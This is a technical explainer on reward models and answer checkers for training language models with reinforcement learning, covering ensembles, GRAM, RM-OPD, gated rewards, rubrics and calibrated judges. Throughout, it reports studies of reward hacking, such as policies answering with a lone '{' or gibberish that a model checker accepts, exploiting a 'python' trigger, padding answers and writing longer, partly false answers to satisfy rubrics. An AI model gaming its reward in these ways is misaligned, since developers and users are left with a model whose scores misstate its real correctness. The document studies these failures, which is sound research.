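Coste and colleagues tested the rules in Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used five proxy reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each, that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

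With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% with the noisy labels. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but the mean did overoptimise when labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, compared with about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The variance grew under the mean rule because the policy moved towards responses that only some members overrated.

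These results are encouraging for errors that arise by chance in training, because such errors differ between ensemble members. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Some exploits survived because every member made similar errors.

Five reward models trained on the same stories are likely to share their errors about mathematics. In the earlier two-feature example, training on stories does not change b, the weight on correctness. Different seeds would give the five models slightly different values of b, but with a style weight of 2, any model with b below 1.2 scores the fluent wrong solution above the terse correct one. If all five do, their mean and lowest scores will also be higher for the wrong solution. Subtracting the variance from the mean would help only if the scores happened to vary more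 for the wrong solution than for the correct one.

Coste and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule protects against overoptimisation only if at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the reward. LASeR similarly needs at least one of its reward models to agree reasonably well with human judgement on each prompt. An ensemble meant to cover both stories and mathematics therefore needs members trained on different data.

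### The cost of a badly matched member

Another problem with combining different reward models is that some of them will be bad at the task. Suppose two reward models each rank 75% of pairs of solutions correctly, with independent, normally distributed errors. The average of their scores ranks 83% correctly. If two models are added whose scores vary just as much but are unrelated to correctness, the average of all four ranks only 75% correctly, no better than one good model alone. With one good model and three useless ones, accuracy falls to 63%.

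Nguyen and colleagues' four reward models come close to this situation. On answers to MMLU questions, Qwen's rankings agreed well with Zephyr's but no better than chance with OLMo's. Its agreement with Eurus was also low (F1 score of 0.58). Policies trained on Qwen's or Zephyr's scores did best on reasoning. Training on the average of all four models' scores gave a policy no better than the average of the four single-model policies.

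Differences in scale can make averaging worse. A reward model whose scores range over 100 points will outweigh one whose scores range over 10, whichever is more accurate. Majority voting avoids this by counting only which response each model prefers. Nguyen and colleagues' agreement method also uses only rankings. It draws 100 pairs of responses per prompt and trains on the ten on which the reward models agree most. This discards many of the pairs on which a weak model contradicts the others, which may be why the method was the best of their ensembles. But it still trains on errors the models share, and its accuracy fell more steeply than LASeR's when the researchers added weaker reward models to the pool.

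Wu and Lu got similar results. They tested an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of four models, which gave less weight to pairs on which the models disagreed. It reached 74.30% on GSM8K, slightly better than majority voting but slightly worse than the best single model. Every model in an ensemble also has to score every response. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, training on averaged scores took twice as long as training with LASeR.

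### One reward model for many tasks

A developer can try to train one reward model that generalises better instead of managing several specialised ones. In Nemotron-Cascade, a larger reward model trained on mixed data was more stable than smaller ones. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) changed the training method and kept the reward models at 3 or 8 billion parameters.

GRAM is a language model that takes a prompt and two responses, then predicts the letter A or B to indicate the better response, without writing any reasoning first. In training, it first learns to write pairs of responses to 400,000 prompts, without labels showing which is better, and then learns to predict human preferences.

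The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each preference as only 90% certain. If z is the model's raw score for the preferred letter minus its score for the other, the loss is

−log σ(z) + 0.1z

Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as z grows, so training always pushes the model to be more confident. With it, the loss is lowest when σ(z) = 0.9, or z ≈ 2.2, and rises beyond that point. This limits how strongly the model can learn to rely on a shortcut feature in the training pairs.

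The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of GRAM and two other reward models. All three were built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same preferences from Unified-Feedback.

| Reward model | New Unified-Feedback pairs | RewardBench chat | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring layer | 69.3 | 80.7 | 67.4 |
| Predicts a letter, without the extra methods | 66.8 | 88.6 | 72.4 |
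| GRAM | 70.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 |

The ordinary reward model beats the basic letter-predicting one on data similar to its training data but does worse on both RewardBench categories. GRAM does best on all three. The reasoning score includes the mathematics pairs in which writing style can reveal the answer, so it may overstate how well GRAM judges correctness.

Wang and colleagues also optimised against GRAM and other reward models, using a separate reward model in place of human judges to measure quality. In best-of-n sampling on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, measured quality began to fall at a KL divergence of about 3, or about 54 samples, with the other reward models. With GRAM it did not fall at up to 244 samples, the most tested. In PPO training on general instructions, the other reward models' scores rose while measured quality fell from early on, but with GRAM both rose. The policy trained with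 GRAM won 12.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 8.8% for the policy trained with the next-best reward model and 4.6% for the starting policy.

In PPO, a response's score is GRAM's estimate of the probability that it beats a reference response written by the policy, averaged over both orders of presentation. The score lies between 0 and 1, so no response can earn a very large reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing responses with a reference also makes training more stable. They didn't use mathematical prompts in these optimisation tests, so GRAM's resistance to hacking in mathematics is unknown. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier began to lose accuracy only after about 400 samples, more than Wang and colleagues tested.

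GRAM's first stage needs example responses but no preference labels, so it could reduce the labelling needed to add a domain. Wang and colleagues tested this on summaries, using 100,000 unlabelled pairs in the first stage and 5,000 labelled summary pairs in the second. Unlabelled text from other domains improved accuracy on summaries, but unlabelled summaries improved it more. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% if the unlabelled pairs included no summaries, 71.6% if they were general text that included some, and 74.7% if they were all summaries. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for mathematics, since training on many solutions does not teach a model which ones are correct.

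### Interference between domains

A reward model can also learn several domains from labelled pairs, but training on one may lower its accuracy on another. Su and colleagues measured this in generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding it for correct verdicts, and compared versions trained on more and more domains. After training on mathematics alone, the model ranked 96.4% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly. This fell to 94.0% when they added code to the training data and to 92.6% when they also added safety. Training on mathematics alone lowered accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%.

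They explain this by conflicting gradients. For domain e, let g_e be the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and λ_e its weight in training. One small step with learning rate η changes the loss for e by about

−η [λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e · g_d)]

where the sum covers all the other domains d. The first term always reduces the loss. If the gradients of two domains point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative and progress on one slows progress on the other. A large enough conflict makes the loss for e rise.

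The accuracy figures alone do not prove this explanation, because adding other domains also shrinks mathematics' share of the training data. Interference is not inevitable. When Sun and colleagues added general preference data to the mathematical training pairs of a similar judge, the judge got better at assessing both correctness and preferences.

RM-OPD, Su and colleagues' remedy, first trains a separate specialist for each domain. A new student model then writes its own critiques, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower. This gives the student feedback on each step of its reasoning, whereas GRPO would reward or penalise the whole critique according to its verdict.

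The specialists are also given written criteria for their domain, such as checking each derivation in mathematics, but the student is not. Adding these criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points but made the critiques about a quarter longer. Another adjustment prevents long critiques from dominating training. Mathematics accounted for 63% of the tokens the student generated, and without this adjustment accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 points in safety.

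The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over four test sets per domain. The first three columns are for models built from DeepSeek-R1's distillation, and the last is for models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Mathematics, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Specialist for each domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 73.7 |
| All domains together, with GRPO | 81.8 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 63.9 |
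| RM-OPD | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 70.6 |

With the DeepSeek model, RM-OPD nearly matches the specialists in mathematics and code and beats the safety specialist. With Qwen, it recovers about two thirds of the mathematical accuracy lost in joint training, so a separate mathematics reward model would still be noticeably more accurate. The comparison between RM-OPD and joint training is fair because both used the same base models and training pairs. However, these accuracies were measured on fixed responses, and a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy, as the *Writing-Zero* results illustrate.

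Creative writing was not one of the three training domains. On it, RM-OPD was slightly worse than joint training at ranking pairs but better at picking the best response from a group. Joint training lowered accuracy on ordinary chat pairs from 59.4% to 58.1%. Su and colleagues did not train a writing specialist, which would be the natural way to extend their method to stories.

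## Checking mathematical answers instead of scoring them

Many developers avoid the problem by checking the final answers to mathematical problems instead of scoring them with the preference reward model. They use that model for tasks such as writing and general chat, which have no answer to check. DeepSeek and Nvidia train this way, and both had seen reasoning scores fall in some runs that used preference rewards.

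### Assigning prompts to rewards

The reward for a prompt usually depends on its dataset, since a mathematics dataset stores a reference answer with each problem. In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues compare this reference with the boxed answer at the end of the policy's response. They leave out problems that are poorly suited to this check, including proofs, problems with several parts, and multiple-choice questions, whose answers a policy can guess.

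Developers can mix the domains in one run or train on them in sequence. In a mixed run, each batch contains prompts from several domains, and the program uses the reward for each prompt's domain. The rewards then need similar scales, or one domain will dominate training. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of responses, but with other algorithms developers may have to rescale them by hand.

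Wang and colleagues trained the policy in stages, first on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. Checking a mathematical answer is far faster than running code, so the mathematics stage does not have to wait for slow tests, and each stage can have its own settings. A later stage may damage what the policy learned earlier, but they argue that this risk is smaller than in training on fixed examples. The policy keeps producing its own responses, so behavior it learned earlier persists if it still earns reward.

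Their results mostly support this. The mathematics stage raised AIME 2025 scores by 1.0 to 7.9 points and lowered Arena-Hard scores by 0.9 to 2.3. The instruction-following stage had lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points, and the mathematics stage then raised it by more than that.

The best order of training stages varies. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers moved instruction following to the start, because training on it harmed performance on human preferences, while later preference training barely affected instruction following. They also added a distillation stage similar to RM-OPD's, with the best earlier checkpoint for each domain as the teacher. Similarly, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers trained a specialist for each domain with that domain's own prompts and rewards, then replaced their earlier mixed stage of reinforcement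 learning with distillation.

### How much the answer check adds

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements directly in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO. Each stage used 5,000 prompts, taken from MATH, a chat collection, or half from each. The reward was either an answer check or the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference reward model. Figures are percentages, and the AIME column averages three years of the contest.

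| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, check for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
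| Mathematics with check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with check | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

On mathematics prompts, training with the reward model worked almost as well as training with the answer check. The difference on MATH500 was one point, or five problems. This is the best evidence that training on mathematics with a strong preference reward model does no harm, at least over the 60 training iterations in each stage.

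This result is weaker evidence that the reward model judges mathematics well. Training on chat prompts alone raised MATH500 scores by about as much, so most of the gain does not seem to require scoring mathematical solutions. Yin and colleagues report no run with random rewards, which would show how much the base model would have improved anyway. When they repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, training with the answer check scored 2.6 points higher than training with the reward model on MATH500 but 1.4 points lower on AIME.

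The two-stage runs look better than the mixed ones, but they also had twice as much training. Using both rewards helps most clearly in chat. A policy trained only with the answer check scored 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and adding chat prompts with the reward model raised this to between 46% and 52% without lowering the MATH500 score.

### The gated reward

A developer may want correct answers that are also well written. Wang and colleagues combined both rewards in a formula that counts the preference score only if the response passes the check:

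r = check + σ(s) if check = 1

r = 0 otherwise

Here s is the preference score, standardised within the group as in GRPO, and σ, the function from the Bradley-Terry model, keeps the second term between 0 and 1.

Suppose a policy writes three solutions to the problem about the baker with 72 rolls, where the correct answer is 9. The preference reward model gives its highest score to a polished solution that gives the answer as 8.

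| Solution | Preference score | s | σ(s) | Check | Reward | Reward after GRPO's standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, ends at 8 | 4 | +1.22 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Clear, ends at 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | +0.91 |
| Terse, ends at 9 | 0 | −1.22 | 0.23 | 1 | 1.23 | +0.49 |

If GRPO used only the preference score, it would make the polished wrong solution more likely and the terse correct one less likely. The gated reward makes both correct solutions more likely, with a larger increase for the clear one.

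Adding the check and σ(s) would also have ranked the wrong solution last, because σ(s) is always below 1. The gate matters more when all three solutions are wrong. The sum would then give the most polished one the highest reward, whereas the gated reward is 0 for all three, so the policy learns nothing from them.

If all three solutions are correct, the check adds 1 to each, so their rewards differ only by the preference score. GRPO standardises these differences, so even small ones produce a full-sized update. A policy that usually solves the problem can therefore still learn to pad its solutions if the reward model gives padded solutions higher scores. The check guards against wrong final answers but not against other kinds of reward hacking.

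Wang and colleagues used the gated reward for instruction following, not mathematics. A check alone would give full marks to a badly written summary that stayed under the requested 300 words, and in early experiments it reduced performance on human preferences. With the gated reward, their 14-billion-parameter model gained 25.1 points on IFEval and lost 2.9 on Arena-Hard. They give no matching figures for the check alone, so it is unclear how much the gate helped. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* dropped the reward model from this stage because later preference training repaired the damage.

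*StructReward* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning about images and text. A response earns credit for matching the steps of a reference solution only if its final answer is correct.

### Correct answers that rule-based checks reject

A checking program can make mistakes too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four mathematical training sets. They treated GPT-4o's judgements as correct, after confirming that these agreed closely with human judgements.

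Rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. A checker may not recognise that 0.5π is the same angle as 90°, or that 3 hours is 180 minutes. The checkers rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, because those models can solve problems with more complicated answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also warns that Math-Verify, a popular checker, can misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

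These errors are less dangerous than they sound. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, gives a simple formula for errors that occur at random. They scale the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

In one study on MATH500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Random errors mostly slow training down while J is positive. In another study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they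 reversed the rewards for only 30%.

A checker's errors are far more harmful when the policy can learn to trigger them. In work the survey reviews, Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic tasks that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. If a checker wrongly rejects an unusual format, the policy cannot exploit the error in this way, but it may learn to avoid the format.

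### Model-based checks and their exploits

A language model can compare an answer with the reference more flexibly than a program can. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker in which a language model rechecks only the answers that a program rejects. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, whose average accuracy on six mathematical test sets was 41.0% before training. Training with the program alone raised this to 55.0%, and adding a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the second checker raised it to 57.3%.

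They then fine-tuned the second checker for the task. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6% accuracy. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's assessment of the same kind of responses did not, and accuracy later collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{", or with long gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct.

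As with preference reward models, verifiers that were more accurate on fixed responses did not always produce better policies. A model can be an unsafe judge even when it is given the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues next tested many checkers with prepared exploits. Meaningless symbols fooled the fine-tuned checker 29.5% of the time and the original checker 23.6% of the time, even though no policy had exploited the original in training. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. If so, a checker that isn't exploited in one training run could still be exploited by a stronger policy or in a longer run.

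The checker xVerify, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, was much more robust. The main types of exploit fooled its 3-billion-parameter version at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Skipping the reasoning may help because a written chain of reasoning gives the policy's text more opportunity to mislead the checker.

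Developers cannot always rely on rules to check answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that using rules or a model makes little difference for numerical answers, but a strong model-based checker becomes very important when answers are harder to verify.

### Errors that a final-answer check misses

Even a perfect comparison of final answers doesn't check how the policy reached them. Suppose the policy answers the baker problem by adding 6 trays to 12 rolls to get 18, then halving that to get 9. The reasoning is nonsense, but the answer is correct, so the policy gets the full reward. Many such rewards could teach it to guess or take shortcuts.

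*Checking the Checkers* describes a logical reasoning test in which models had to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels came out right, and trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Process reward models can score the steps of a solution, but policies have exploited these reward models too.

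Answer checks do not work for proofs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nvidia's researchers trained a model to imitate about 800,000 examples of writing and checking proofs in ordinary language, all produced by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model scored 72.9% on 60 olympiad-style proof problems when it could check and revise its own work. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale also graded this test, so the grades may have been biased towards its own style. When the researchers used it to grade proofs by another DeepSeek model, it gave them 78.6%, close to the 80.2% from human experts.

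A proof written in a formal language such as Lean can be checked without a judge. Lean's kernel, a small program, verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. The reward can then be 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, so a policy cannot earn it with a persuasive but invalid argument.

The remaining weakness is the formal statement. Lean checks a proof against the statement as written, which may differ from the intended problem. If a statement accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, anything can be proved from it, so the proof is worthless. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were true for trivial reasons like this one, and others were impossible to prove. Translating ordinary answers into Lean automatically adds another source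 of error. One system translated answers this way and then tried to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Neither a final-answer check nor Lean rewards clarity. A human expert who reviewed *Nemotron-Cascade 2*'s proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad found that the model had solved the first five of the six problems, but that some proofs were too long and included unnecessary steps. A student who wants an explanation may care about clarity as much as about the answer.

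### Rubrics

Developers can try to reward such qualities with a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The model answers narrower questions than "which response is better?", so it might be harder to exploit.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the training rubrics to the same responses, so any disagreement must come from the checkers' judgements and not from the criteria.

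Every 25 training iterations, the three panel members judged the criteria that the training checker had newly begun to credit. A credit counted as wrong if all three rejected it. With the weak checker, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

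Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, though this figure has a different denominator. Typical errors included accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim the response never stated.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics were at fault. They had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong checker against those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

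The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The policy could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. A better checker would not fix this, because it would only apply the same incomplete rubric more accurately.

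The study ran each setting only once, and its final judges are also language models. A panel of several models may be less independent than it looks. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Training without reference answers

Many mathematical questions have a definite answer that nobody has recorded. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor tried to replace the answer key with a language model's estimate of whether a solution is correct. Given the problem and a solution, their judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the final answer is right, without writing any text. The program runs the judge twice, reversing the order of its options the second time, and averages the two probabilities to reduce position bias.

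The program then corrects the average, p, for over- or underconfidence:

r = σ(a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b)

The researchers fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. Unlike a preference score, this reward estimates the probability that an answer is correct. When the researchers converted a preference reward model's raw scores into probabilities, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

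Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems for 100 steps, and only the reward differed. One control used the answer key and another used random rewards. A third used the language model that the judge was trained from, with the same correction.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Underlying language model | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
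| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

On MATH500, training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key. Random rewards produced no significant gain, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's rewards, not from training alone. This control makes the test stronger than most of the experiments with preference reward models, which had no such control. The calibrated judge's lead over its underlying language model was not significant, so an ordinary judge of the same size might have been nearly as good.

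The judge was less reliable on harder problems. In a second experiment, the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, with a reward that gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge estimated that 28% of the policy's answers were correct, when 17% were. MATH500 accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the policy was trained with the answer key. Each result came from one run, so the difference could be chance.

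Partial credit may be more useful as an addition to the answer key. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all score 0 against the key and GRPO provides no training signal, but partial credit can still distinguish a nearly correct answer from one that is far off. The combination reached 75.7%, again too close to the score with the answer key alone to count as an improvement.

The main experiment also made the judge's task easier than it would be in practice. The judge was about 15 times larger than the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself. MATH has been public since 2021, so some of its answers may have been in the judge's training data. On programming tasks, which the researchers tested without training a policy, only 74% of the answers the judge rated above 0.9 were correct. A developer training a leading model would have no larger model to use as the judge,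 and the problems without known answers would often be the hardest for the judge.
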